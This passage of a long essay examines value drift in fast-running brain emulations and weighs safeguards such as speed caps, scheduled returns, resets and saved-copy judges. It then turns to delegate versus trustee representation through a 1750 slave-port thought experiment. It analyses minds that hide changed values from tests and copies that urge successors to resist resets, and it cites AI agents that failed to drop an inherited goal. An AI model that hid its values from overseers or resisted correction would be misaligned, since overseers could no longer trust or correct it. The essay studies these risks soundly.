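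An agent society's culture is also hard to distinguish from role-play. Language models have learned from many stories about feuds, elections and small towns, and an agent that sets fire to a simulated library may just be continuing such a story. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers need to measure what agents expect of each other before they can call a regular pattern of behaviour a norm. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026), agents reproduced some of the ways human gossip enforces norms, but they did less of the back-and-forth in which people work out a shared judgement of someone. Emulations would bring real attachments and resentments to such conversations, so their norms could be much harder to change.

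The direction agents' values moved probably won't carry over to emulations either, since it depends on how companies trained each model. The findings most likely to apply are those about how a group forms and works. Sorting, for example, requires only that minds differ and can choose who they associate with. If emulations who valued privacy moved to one city and those who didn't moved to another, the cities would diverge even if nobody changed their mind. Copies of one person would also share hidden quirks, whether they ran on silicon or neurons.

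Inherited drift could also affect emulations, though less directly. Suppose an emulation takes over a research project from a predecessor who had gradually stopped consulting the public. It would read years of files in which nobody consulted the public, and might reasonably assume that this was how the project worked. Unlike a language model, it could remember the public it came from and ask why the consultations had stopped. But after several handovers, that memory might be centuries old in subjective time, and the files much more recent.

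## Re-synchronization and other safeguards

A project could keep old files and habits from building up by limiting how long any emulation works before it slows down, rejoins ordinary society or is replaced by a fresh copy. Re-synchronization means periodically returning fast minds to ordinary society or slowing them to its speed. Other safeguards use copies saved at the start of the project to do the work in short stretches or to check the minds that have worked longer. Nobody has tried any of this on an emulation, so the drawbacks are easier to estimate than the benefits.

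### Speed limits

The simplest safeguard is a cap on *k*. If drift, adaptation or reflection takes ten subjective years to change a community's values, the change takes two calendar years at *k* = 5 but less than four days at *k* = 1,000. Ordinary people have a reasonable chance of noticing the slower change and objecting to it.

However, a speed cap doesn't reduce how much a mind changes over a given amount of work. A task that needs fifty subjective years exposes the minds doing it to fifty years of change at any speed, unless ordinary people use the extra calendar time to correct them. A cap also doesn't limit copying, so an employer could still make thousands of copies of the most obedient worker.

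In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Slow hardware limits the speed of emulations without any enforcement, but once faster hardware exists, a legal speed limit depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers, and more likely to destabilize world politics if processing time is easy to steal. An emulation that could move to a stolen machine could ignore the legal limit.

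### Returning at intervals

A more flexible rule would let minds run fast but make them come back. Suppose they work for a subjective period *S* at speed-up *k*, then spend a calendar period *R* among ordinary people at human speed. One cycle contains *S* + *R* of subjective time and takes *S*/*k* + *R* of calendar time, so

effective speed-up = (*S* + *R*) / (*S*/*k* + *R*).

This is the earlier formula for average speed-up, rewritten for scheduled returns. The figures that follow are an original calculation and come from no published source. With one fast year followed by a 30-day return, the effective speed-up at *k* = 1,000 is

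(365 + 30) / (0.365 + 30) ≈ 13.

Faster hardware barely raises the effective speed-up. As *k* grows, *S*/*k* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 + *S*/*R*, about 13.2 in this case.

| Schedule | *k* = 5 | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fast year, then 30 days | 3.8 | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| 1 fast year, then 7 days | 4.7 | 51 | 53 |
| 10 fast years, then 30 days | 4.8 | 109 | 123 |
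| 100 fast years, then 30 days | 5.0 | 549 | 1,216 |

At *k* = 1,000, a project can keep most of its speed only if its members stay away for about a century at a time, but the returns are supposed to prevent long absences.

At *k* = 1,000, with a month at home after every fast year, the project that needs ten years of research and has two calendar years left would still meet its deadline, finishing in about ten months instead of four days. At *k* = 5, the same schedule would take 2.8 years and the project would miss its deadline.

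### What a month at home would change

Returns are worth the delay only if they bring values back. In Germany, the gap between East and West on support for the sick closed by about 9% a year at first, which is less than 1% a month. If returns work at that rate, and values follow the earlier random walk with a typical step of one point per subjective year, the typical gap after 24 fast years would be 4.9 points without returns and 4.5 points with a 30-day return after each year. The returns would stretch nine days of work over two calendar years and reduce the gap only slightly.

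If each return closed half of the gap, the gap would stay near one point. A return could have that much effect, because a month with old friends and family may influence someone far more than years of sharing a country with strangers. The friends and family would also have had little time to change, since a fast year at *k* = 1,000 lasts about nine calendar hours. Nobody knows which figure is more accurate, and the safeguard's value depends on it.

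Even a return that changed nobody's mind would give the public 30 days to examine the work, question the people who did it and decide whether to allow another fast year. This oversight could be a better reason for returns than their effect on values, at least until someone has measured that effect.

### Exchanging members

A project could also send home a few people at a time and replace them with newcomers. In the island model, a small, steady number of arrivals is enough to limit drift. Five arrivals per 25-year generation would come to 200 per calendar year at *k* = 1,000, and the project could scan these volunteers in advance. Stored scans would go out of date slowly, since a recruit stored for a calendar year would be only one year behind public opinion in the rest of humanity, even though the fast society would have run for a thousand subjective years in that time.

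Postings would be easier on emulations' families than they were on the families of colonial officials. Five subjective years at *k* = 1,000 take 44 calendar hours, so an emulation could leave on Friday evening and be home by Sunday afternoon. Its family would hardly have missed it, though it would return with five years of experiences they had not shared.

The main difficulty is that newcomers might have to learn centuries of accumulated work before contributing much, and would spend those years being taught by the residents whose values they were supposed to correct. If the residents chose the newcomers, they would probably choose people like themselves, and the exchange would become another form of selection. A lottery among ordinary citizens would prevent that, but many winners would be less able than the people they replaced.

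### Resets and short-lived copies

A reset ends a running copy and starts another from an earlier saved state. Suppose a project emulates a brilliant scientist with an exceptional record of integrity, runs the emulation at very high speed and resets it every subjective hour. Each version can leave a written report for the next. People's values rarely change much in an hour, so the project could get a thousand years of work from a mind that was never more than a subjective hour past its saved state.

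Shulman gives this as a reason, besides higher productivity, for superorganisms to use short-lived copies. He also suggests resets for treaty inspectors. Two hostile states could form joint teams from copies of people each side trusted, let the teams look anywhere, and allow them to send only short, public messages. Regular resets would erase any military secrets the inspectors had learned.

Resets would also help with a fault in an emulated brain's learning rules that might take years to appear. If no copy works for longer than a subjective month, its makers can run a trial copy for that long, which takes 43 minutes at *k* = 1,000, and then examine it. This way they never have to rely on a mind with more experience than the ones they have tested.

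All of this depends heavily on the choice of the saved state. If the scan was poor, or the scientist was less honest than everyone thought, every later version would have the same defect.

### What resets sacrifice

A reset erases skills along with any change in values. A version that reads 250 words a minute and lives for an hour can read 15,000 words. If each version adds 200 words to the notes for later versions, the 76th will have to spend its whole life reading them. A version that lives for a 50-hour week can read 750,000 words, but its values also have more time to change.

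Some work can't easily be passed on in notes of any length. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof, and he needed more than another year to repair a gap in it. A mathematician who started afresh each month would have to use notes to rebuild a sense of which approaches were promising. Resets may hinder work on moral questions even more, because a project that resets its thinkers every month can't show the public what a thoughtful person would conclude after ten years of reflection.

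Notes can also bring back the changes that resets are meant to remove. This happened with AI agents that inherited the record of a predecessor that had drifted. In the longest of these tests, Menon and colleagues found that most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable shares their predecessor had bought. A fresh copy of an emulation could likewise make good decisions but leave its predecessors' bad ones in place.

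Thinking before acting may help. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed the original instruction so that the goal was to cut emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version that reasoned before answering usually did. A person who clearly remembered the original purpose might do better than either version, but only if the project gave each new copy time to question its instructions and the notes.

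A version whose values had changed could also deliberately use the notes to influence its successors, for example by persuading them to resist being reset. The project could limit the notes to results that other people can check, such as proofs. This would make the notes safer but leave out most of what a successor needed to know.

### Many copies thinking briefly

Using many copies shortens the time each one spends away. Suppose copies can share nine-tenths of a ten-year project, but one mind has to do the rest in sequence. A thousand copies would finish in about a year at human speed, or in under eleven weeks at *k* = 5. No copy would be away for much more than one subjective year. If one mind had to do half the project in sequence, it would be away for five subjective years no matter how many copies helped.

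Copies of an emulation can also check each other. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers how an institution run by advanced AI could keep the same goals for millions of years, and many of its proposals could apply to emulations. One is to have many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently, then take a majority vote. If each of five copies has an independent 10% chance of drifting to a wrong answer, the chance that three or more do is under 1%.

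Voting can't correct a change that affects all the copies in the same way. Copies of one person would share hidden tendencies, as the identical AI agents did in the naming game, so a bad argument that persuaded one copy might well persuade most. The copies could also quarrel, because, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, people partly care about themselves in particular, so each copy might put its own happiness ahead of the others'.

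### Saved copies as judges

A saved copy can judge the work of minds that have changed since it was made. Finnveden and colleagues describe a procedure for important decisions or unfamiliar situations:

1. The institution starts several copies from the original saved state.
2. It tells them only what they need to know to judge the case, and gives each of them the evidence and arguments in a different order.
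3. The copies compare their conclusions, and can also advise on how to brief further copies.

Suppose a fast society decides, after three subjective centuries, that its members may read each other's memories without permission. If a fresh copy hears an accurate summary of this decision and is sure the decision breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken, the society's values have probably changed. If the copies' verdicts depend on which argument they heard first, the question may have no stable answer. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest having less experienced copies supervise researchers and approve every new insight or design.

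Unlike the public, judges can run as fast as the minds they judge. If they spent a subjective month on a review after every fast year, each review would take 43 minutes of calendar time at *k* = 1,000. The project could still complete about 920 fast years of work in a calendar year, compared with 12 if everyone went home for 30 days after each fast year.

The hardest part is telling drift from learning. A judge who rejects a conclusion may have caught a mistake or may know less than the people who reached it, and learning everything they know may change the judge as it changed them. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution that feared drift enough could refuse to consider a troublesome argument at all. In the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and even technological progress to avoid dilemmas that its original values couldn't settle. A public that had hired fast minds to think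 through moral questions would then be left with its original opinions.

Judges would protect the public only if the public, or someone it trusted, kept the saved copies and could enforce the judges' verdicts. At high *k*, the fast minds would probably have to write the briefings, because nobody else could keep up with their work. If the fast minds disagreed, the judges could hear from both sides. If they all agreed, a separate group of copies would have to check the briefings for omissions.

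### What tests can miss

All these safeguards work better if someone can detect a change in values. Finnveden and colleagues imagine testing a digital person by making many copies and holding thousands of conversations with them, some relaxed, some highly stressful and some under the influence of drugs. Other copies would spend years in different environments. They think this should give an excellent understanding of the person's goals.

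But tests measure behavior, which may not reveal a mind's values. Bradley and Saad (2025) observe in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that a prisoner can have strong reasons to behave well without sharing the prison's aims, and that an emulation in a secure laboratory could behave well for the same reasons.

Testers also cannot stage every situation. For example, an emulation could decide to misbehave only when shown the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but if nobody can find them, testers cannot create the situation. A more realistic problem is a slow change over decades, which would cost too much to simulate for every mind. Finnveden and colleagues suggest closer supervision in unprecedented situations and tools that read an emulation's goals directly from its computations. Nobody knows whether such tools would work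 well enough.

Repeated testing can also favour changes that the tests miss. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 emulations have changed values, and 10 of those 100 hide the change. A test catches 90% of those that don't hide it but only 10% of those that do. After two rounds, about nine changed emulations remain among some 900, and eight of the nine are hiding the change. The tests have cut the share of changed emulations from 10% to 1%, but if the project makes new copies only of those that pass, it will keep copying the ones that hide their values best.

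### Consent and the ending of copies

An emulation would plausibly be a person, so even an effective safeguard could be unethical. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company keeps her in secure virtual environments, erases her memories, deletes copies of her and limits her ability to reflect on her own values. They argue that this amounts to imprisoning an innocent person, destroying many others and stunting Emma's development. In their view, the company would have to justify this treatment even if there were only a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's.

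A volunteer could agree to resets before being scanned. Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give valid consent, because the company shapes her mind before she is able to agree and deceives her about her situation. Those objections are much weaker for a copy of an adult who understood the plan. But Bradley and Saad add that earlier consent doesn't guarantee later consent, and this applies to any emulation. After a month's work, a copy might have made a friend or be close to finishing a proof, and no longer want to end. If the project ended the copy anyway, it would be relying on a promise the copy now rejected. If the project let it continue, the reset would fail for exactly those copies that had changed.

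The harm of a reset may depend on how much it erases. Losing an hour resembles forgetting the end of a party, while losing fifty years of friendships and work seems much closer to death. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that simply applying current human norms to digital minds would not always be appropriate. That leaves open how much time a reset must erase to count as killing.

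Storing a copy instead of deleting it might avoid the worst of this. Bradley and Saad reply that a project would still need to decide when to save a copy and make sure nobody destroyed it later. Stored minds might also have a claim to run again. Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge, argues that if it would be wrong to end a biological person's life in some condition, it would be wrong to end an emulation in the same condition. He worries that this could leave many damaged emulations needing resources indefinitely, with no realistic prospect of a cure.

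*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* suggests letting temporary copies retire at a slower speed, which is kinder. A project that replaced one worker every subjective year at *k* = 1,000 would have 1,000 retirees after a calendar year. If the hardware required is proportional to speed, running all of them at human speed would take as much hardware as running the one fast worker. It would take far more on the machine described in the LessWrong memo, where just holding one emulation in memory requires at least 10,000 chips.

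Running the retirees more slowly would save money but cut them off from ordinary people. Gizmodo asks whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, one of the "time-rate rights" Sandberg has suggested. Hanson objects in *Random Rights Are Bad* that such a right could prevent some lives from being offered at all, just as requiring restaurants to include free drinks can make a cheap meal unavailable. This objection is reasonable for emulations who bargain freely for their terms, but less convincing for a government's representatives, whose employer could decide to pay for a decent retirement.

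### Rivals who skip the safeguards

While one project returns to human speed for 30 days, a rival at *k* = 1,000 can do 82 years of work. Each project may therefore conclude that being careful would put it too far behind, even if all of them would prefer that everyone be careful. The post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes a similar problem with AI. It predicts that emulations would use computing power much less efficiently than large AI models, so people who relied on emulations would probably first need to pause more dangerous AI research. It also argues that an emulation would drift from its original without countermeasures, and would have to keep studying her just to understand her goals.

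A company might say that if it treated its emulations well, a less scrupulous rival would win and treat them worse. Bradley and Saad answer that every company can use this excuse, so it helps create the race used to justify it. They add that the leading company has a special duty not to start a race. This is a good criticism of the leader, but it doesn't help a careful project that is already behind, which would need an enforceable agreement. Inspectors could check computers' speeds and logs more easily than anyone's values, so an agreement on speed limits or returns might be the most practical, provided that nobody had hidden hardware.

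Hanson argues in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that strict control of digital minds could amount to slavery and end badly for humans when the minds overthrew it. Frequent resets would make a revolt harder to organize, since no copy would have long to plan one. His warning applies better to a large, long-lived society under constant surveillance, whose members would have time and a reason to resist.

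He would let digital minds change their values in about the same way, and about as much, as humans would have changed theirs if digital minds didn't exist, even if the changes came sooner. At *k* = 1,000, that could mean accepting a thousand years of change in one calendar year. Nobody could check whether humans would have made the same changes, so his standard gives principals little practical guidance about when to object.

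### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main cost | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Change too fast for the public to notice | Calendar time | Owners can control their hardware |
| Returns at human speed | Drift and adaptation | Effective speed-up of at most 1 + *S*/*R* | Weeks of contact can undo years of change |
| Exchange of members | Drift, and selection if a lottery picks the newcomers | Training, and perhaps ability | Residents will listen to newcomers |
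| Resets | Any change within a copy, and selection among copies | Skills, long reflection and possibly lives | Notes won't pass on changed values, and copies will keep consenting |
| Many brief copies | Long absences and random drift | Work that needs one line of thought | Copies make independent mistakes |
| Saved judges | Large changes by any route | Some genuine moral learning | Judges can get an honest briefing without changing themselves |
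| Repeated tests | Changes that show in behaviour | Hardware, privacy and trust | Conduct under test reveals values |

Technical research could rely mainly on copies that work for a subjective month and hand over results that ordinary people can check. Moral deliberation needs longer lives, so it would have to rely more on saved judges, and on returns to ordinary speed before any decision that would be hard to undo. If such decisions came up once every hundred fast years, a 30-day return before each would still leave an effective speed-up of about 549 at *k* = 1,000.

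## Betrayal or moral progress

Imagine that an English port in 1750, whose merchants buy and sell enslaved Africans, could send a representative to think at *k* = 1,000. He has to decide how the town should vote in a national assembly on trade, labour and law. He leaves on 1 March, experiences a century of reading and argument, and comes home on 7 April as an abolitionist who intends to vote against the trade that made the town rich.

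Now suppose he comes home valuing only work. Music bores him, he hasn't missed his children in decades, and he plans to vote for a law against holidays.

Most people today would say that the abolitionist had learned something and that the man who valued only work had gone badly wrong. The townspeople would have trouble seeing the difference, because in both cases someone they trusted has come back wanting what they don't want, sure that he is right. A saved copy of him, asked to judge the two men, might reject both, because it would still hold the opinions the town held on 1 March. Any safeguard strict enough to preserve those opinions would also have stopped the abolitionist.

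### Delegates and trustees

If the town wanted a delegate, both men have betrayed it. Econlib's *Miscellaneous Writings*, an edition of works by the politician Edmund Burke, describes the radically democratic view that a representative is only an agent, who carries out local voters' wishes even against his own judgement. But a town that wanted only this already knew its wishes, so it had no reason to send anyone away to think.

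A trustee uses his own judgement on the voters' behalf. Burke defended this role in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in 1774, on the day he became a member of Parliament for the city, a slave-trading port. He told the voters that he owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment". He thought it made no sense for one set of people to hear the arguments and another set, perhaps three hundred miles away, to decide. He also accepted that a representative had strict duties to put the voters' interests before his own and to communicate with them without reserve.

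Burke's argument defends the abolitionist less well than it seems to. Burke conceded that if government were only a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. A trustee who learns that a new tax will ruin the harbour can overrule voters who support it, because they all want the harbour to prosper. People who disagree about whether slavery is wrong may not share a goal in this way. Someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers can still treat the disagreement as a matter of judgement. But if values are ultimately preferences, it is a matter of will, and Burke's concession favours the town.

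Burke also said that a member of Parliament belongs to the whole nation and should not promote a local interest that harms the rest of the community. This supports the abolitionist if enslaved people count as part of that community. Around 1780, Burke drafted a code to regulate and eventually end both the slave trade and slavery.

Bristol's voters still had some control over Burke. He had angered them by, among other things, supporting freer trade with Ireland. The editor of his speech thinks Burke was probably right, but by the election of 1780 he obviously couldn't win, so he withdrew and took a safe seat that his patron provided. A trustee's independence is less alarming when voters can remove him after six years, but a trustee running at *k* = 1,000 would experience 6,000 years in that time.

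In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argues that representatives need independence, because someone who only passes on instructions is a messenger, and responsiveness, because someone who ignores what people want is acting for himself. On her account, a representative acts in people's interest and is not normally in conflict with their wishes. When he is, he owes them a good explanation of why their wishes are at odds with their interest.

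The man who values only work could tell the town that a law against holidays would make it richer, but he doesn't care whether the town is rich. The abolitionist has a better reason, but it concerns the interests of enslaved people, who had no part in choosing him. He could add that slavery corrupts the masters, though that isn't what changed his mind. So on Pitkin's account, the abolitionist might be right about slavery but no longer represent the town.

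### Promises to an earlier self

The town might try to prevent all this by asking its representative to commit himself before he leaves. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a similar commitment. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he does lose them, and asks her to revoke the document.

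Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. An exception is when the recipient's judgement is clouded, as with a smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes and now pleads for one. But the Russian is calm and sane. His wife can think she is still bound only if she thinks she made the promise to somebody else, the young man she married. Parfit finds this reasonable. Like Lewis, he thinks that the connections between different parts of a life weaken by degrees, so it can be more accurate to divide the life into successive selves, as historians divide English history into periods.

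Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the young man is breaking one of Parfit's own rules. Parfit thinks people can plausibly bind only their present selves by a promise, but the land will belong to the later self, so the young man is giving away someone else's inheritance. Beck adds that about twenty years have passed for the wife too, so if she has become a later self, her promise no longer binds her. The husband has also kept many of his memories, traits and projects, so he may still have some right to release her.

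The point about the wife wouldn't apply to a fast representative. He would have lived for a century since making the agreement, while the people he made it with would have lived for 37 days and would still be the same selves by anyone's standard. Beck's first point would still apply, because the man who left in March would be trying to bind someone very different.

Another, simpler reason to doubt such commitments is that they can protect bad ideals and harm other people. Suppose the young Russian approves of serfdom and makes his wife promise never to let him free his serfs. If he wants to free them at fifty, hardly anyone would think she should refuse. So the appeal of Parfit's story depends partly on which ideals the young man has, and partly on who else the promise affects. No agreement between husband and wife could give either of them a right to keep serfs. Similarly, a promise made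 in March could not settle whether the town should listen to an abolitionist in April.

### Accepting change or counting it as a loss

Hanson's standard in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* allows digital minds to change about as much as humans would have changed without them. That permits a good deal of change, whether or not it is an improvement. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) defends a similar tolerance against people who fear that advanced AI will want strange things. He says their argument would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. When people answer that AI might change faster, he replies that he isn't sure why he should care about clock time rather than the number of events the minds live through.

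Clock time matters to the people who are alive at the start. Between 1750 and 2050, ordinary change is spread over about twelve generations. Each can argue with the one before, and nobody who was an adult in 1750 has to live under the laws of 2050. At *k* = 1,000, fast minds live through three centuries in under four months, so people alive at the start could have to live under laws that would normally have arrived in the time of their distant descendants. This is a reason to limit how quickly new values are applied to other people, but not to stop fast minds from changing their own.

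Other people count a large change in values as a loss, however long it takes. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a debate in which Katja, arguing against Hanson, says it would be bad if most of the value of the long-term future went to value systems that produced nothing she thinks is good. She also questions whether human values have changed that much, while Hanson points to changes in attitudes to gender, family, work and religion. If she is right that past changes were small, they offer little reassurance about much larger ones.

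Hanson's comparison with human descendants can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Someone who expects ordinary people's values to drift into something worthless could, without inconsistency, decide to restrain ordinary people as well as the fast minds. But a town that had successfully restrained its descendants in 1750 might still be trading in slaves. Anyone who thinks their own values could contain a mistake that bad has a reason to leave room for change. Hanson's tolerance leaves plenty of room, but it doesn't help the town decide which of its two possible representatives to worry about.

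### Trusting extended thought

A more hopeful view is that values tend to improve when people think about them for long enough. The idea of a long reflection relies on this. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, quotes a research agenda suggesting that the reflection might last tens of thousands of years and precede decisions such as whether to settle other stars. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, calls the idea "spectacularly bad" and collects proposed lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years.

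A long period of reflection would be hard to enforce, because somebody would have to prevent every irreversible project for longer than any government has ever lasted. Fast minds at *k* = 1,000 could complete ten thousand years of reflection in ten calendar years, though a million would still take a thousand. But the public would then have to accept conclusions it had hardly helped to reach.

In *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed giving a powerful AI a mathematical definition of its goal. The goal would be whatever a particular person would eventually write down after thinking in a simulated environment with practically unlimited time and computing power. The AI would act on its best estimate of what the person would write, so it wouldn't have to run the simulation or wait for the result. But the imagined person's values could change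 while thinking for so long, as a fast representative's could. If the person would come to care only about work after four hundred years, an AI that estimated this correctly would try to make everyone work.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, puts similar trust in minds that would actually be run. This pseudonymous blogger wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions and to change their values as they do philosophy. The AIs would first have to show, among other things, that they weren't scheming, that they changed their minds only for good reasons, and that they had made good decisions when less was at stake.

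These proposals work best if extended thought leads to one result or a narrow range of results, which it may not. People have conflicting principles, attachments and gut reactions, rather than a fixed list of basic values that more information would help them apply. The facts don't determine how far a neat principle should override a strong reaction. The order of events can matter too. A representative who read the Stoics before he fell in love might end up with different values from a copy who did so in the reverse order.

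It is also unclear who should choose the method of reflection. The representative may be as divided about methods as he is about slavery. Leaving the choice to his wiser self is circular, because different methods would produce different wiser selves. And for any process, a longer one with more checks is always possible and might find a mistake in it.

These are serious objections to treating the outcome of reflection as the single correct answer, but weaker objections to using it as advice, since methods that disagree about a lot may still agree on some things. Fast minds would also make it possible to test how much a view depends on accidents of experience. The town could send twenty copies of its representative to live through a century with different books and companions, and have them all back in 37 days. If nineteen returned as abolitionists but the twenty split evenly on banning the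 theatre, their view of slavery would depend much less on such accidents than their view of the theatre.

### A changed mind's approval

Both representatives approve of how their values have changed, but this proves little, because they are judging the change by the values it gave them. Almost any change in values could pass this test. For example, if a head injury left someone caring only about collecting buttons, he would be grateful for the injury because it led him to collect them.

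Requiring the representative to approve of a change in his values in advance is too strict. On 1 March he would have been horrified to learn that he would soon oppose the trade his friends made their living from. A rule that allowed only changes he already welcomed would exclude most of the moral discoveries that would make sending him worthwhile.

Readers today are in a similar position to the changed representative. They approve of abolition partly because they grew up in a society that abolition helped to create. People raised in a society that valued only work would presumably be just as satisfied with its history. If abolition was progress, there should be an argument for it that doesn't depend on the approval of the people it shaped.

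### Where the new values came from

A useful test is whether the process that changed the representative would have produced the same view without good reasons for it. Suppose the man who values only work spent his century among emulations whose employers kept copying the versions that worked longest. The version that came home would love work even if the arguments for it were poor, so his conviction would be evidence of what the employers preferred, not of how people should live.

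The abolitionist may have changed his mind after studying survivors' accounts of the Atlantic crossing. If they had described a comfortable voyage, he would probably have kept his old opinion. His view therefore depended on evidence relevant to whether slavery was wrong.

Causes are rarely so easy to identify. Historians still disagree about why Britain turned against the slave trade. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that the declining economic importance of the West Indies was a major cause. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. If Drescher, Kaufmann and Pape are right, self-interest explains much less than Williams thought.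 But people have had two centuries to study this case, and the town would have only weeks to judge its representative.

Good reasons may also have no effect unless circumstances are favourable. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that people who are safe and prosperous extend moral concern to outsiders more readily, and that signs of disease, scarcity or hostile groups tend to make people exclude them. On this theory, emulations who competed for barely enough hardware would probably care less about ordinary humans, while a secure and well-funded team might come to care about more beings than the public does.

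A suspicious cause doesn't make a view false. If a rich abolitionist had paid to copy only the versions of the representative who opposed slavery, the version that came home would still be right about slavery. But the town would have no reason to take the representative's word for it, and he would have to convince people with arguments they could check.

### Agreement between separate groups

Agreement is better evidence when several groups reach it independently. Suppose five groups consider the case against slavery separately. If the case is sound, each has an 80% chance of accepting it, and if it is unsound, each has a 30% chance. When all five accept it, the odds that the case is sound rise by a factor of

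(0.8/0.3)⁵ ≈ 135.

That figure holds only if the groups' mistakes are independent. Five groups whose employers all favoured long hours could easily come home devoted to work, and their agreement would add almost no evidence beyond what one group provided. Twenty copies of one merchant would have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they would share his blind spots.

In 1750, this test could have given the wrong answer about slavery. Societies with little or no contact had accepted some form of it for thousands of years. But the free people in those societies shared an interest in other people's unpaid labour, and they rarely consulted the enslaved. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled in many of the same places, which is evidence that they had never agreed. So the groups should have different interests, and some should consist of people who would be harmed if the answer were wrong,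 such as the children of the man who values only work.

### Explaining the change step by step

Some slaveholders of the time came to accept the case against slavery. John Woolman, a Quaker tailor from New Jersey, published an essay against keeping slaves in 1754 and spent years visiting Quakers who owned them. He appealed to beliefs they already held, such as the duty to treat others as they would want to be treated themselves. In 1758, the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia urged its members to free their slaves, and in 1776 it decided to expel those who refused.

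The abolitionist could therefore give the town an explanation that people with money at stake might accept. The man who values only work could probably give the first few steps of his explanation, since the townspeople already admire hard work and disapprove of idleness. He would have more trouble explaining why friendship matters only if it increases output, because anyone who has a friend would see that he had left something out.

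A fast society has to explain its change in values to the original public. Suppose it changes its values in a hundred small steps, and 90% of the people who have taken each step approve of the next one. It may still end up with values that nearly everyone who was there at the start would reject. Approval at each step is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it sounds.

Good explanations can take much longer than the reflection they describe. The Philadelphia Quakers needed 22 years to get from Woolman's essay to the decision of 1776, while the representative needed 37 days to change his mind. Some conclusions may also be impossible to explain, because after several thousand subjective years a mind might value something for which ordinary people had no concept. People could still choose to trust the mind, but only on the basis of its record.

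People can also accept an explanation for bad reasons. A man with a century of practice in debate might be able to persuade the town of almost anything. The town could guard against this by having two equally practised copies argue opposite sides to separate groups of citizens. If each copy easily persuaded its group, the citizens would be responding more to skill than to the arguments.

### The power to refuse

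A veto protects the town from its representative's mistakes when the other checks fail. It would let the citizens keep their holidays even if they couldn't find the flaw in a clever speech for abolishing them. But the merchants would also use it to keep the slave trade. A veto doesn't show whose values are better, and it leaves the town's own mistakes in place.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that if AIs reached moral conclusions that most people disliked, people would probably ignore them, so advice alone might achieve little. One objection is that handing decisions to AIs would disenfranchise humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that elected governments already decide things for the public, and that on some plausible views the quality of decisions matters more than whether the public had a say. Human control could also leave huge numbers of digital minds without political rights.

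The comparison with elected governments is weak because voters can remove a government, as Bristol's voters in effect removed Burke, but might have no way to remove minds far more capable than their own. The point about digital minds is much stronger. If emulations are people, a public with a permanent veto over them in some ways resembles the town's free citizens in 1750, who decided what happened to others who had no vote.

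Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise, in which present human values would govern the nearby region of space and the AIs would pursue the greatest value elsewhere. Similarly, the town could keep its customs while the representative's ideas governed a new colony. That would be a reasonable way to settle a disagreement about holidays, but it wouldn't help the people in the holds of the town's ships.

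### Better values and the right to act on them

Whether the representative's new values are better and whether he may act on them without consent are separate questions. Buchanan and Powell's account helps answer the first. Abolition fits their central kind of moral progress, in which people come to recognize the equal standing of those they had wrongly excluded. They also count it as progress when people stop condemning things that were never wrong, such as lending money at interest. The man who values only work could claim that he has overcome an old prejudice in favour of rest. But he has stopped caring about rest, music and children without showing that they were worthless. To assess his claim, the town would have to ask what they had contributed to people's lives.

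The right to act depends more on whose lives the decision controls. A law against holidays would control the lives of the people who refuse it, and their refusal would be a strong reason not to force it on them, even if a life of constant work were somehow best. The town's refusal to give up the slave trade has much less moral force, because the consent of the people it enslaves matters most, and they never gave the town any authority over them.

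This argument is open to abuse, since anyone with a cause can claim to speak for victims. A representative might come home convinced that the town must give up everything it owns for the sake of insects, or of people who will live in a million years. He might be right, but neither group can confirm that he understands what it needs, whereas enslaved people could say for themselves that they wanted to be free. The case for overriding the people who sent him is weaker when only he can speak for the supposed victims.

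How he acts also matters. He could tell the town he has changed his mind and refuse to vote for the slave trade, much as Spanish officials openly suspended orders they thought unjust. That would leave the town free to send someone else. Voting for abolition against its instructions would go further, because he would be using power the town had lent him. Hiding his change of mind until after the vote would deceive the people who trusted him, and they could reasonably feel betrayed even if he was right.

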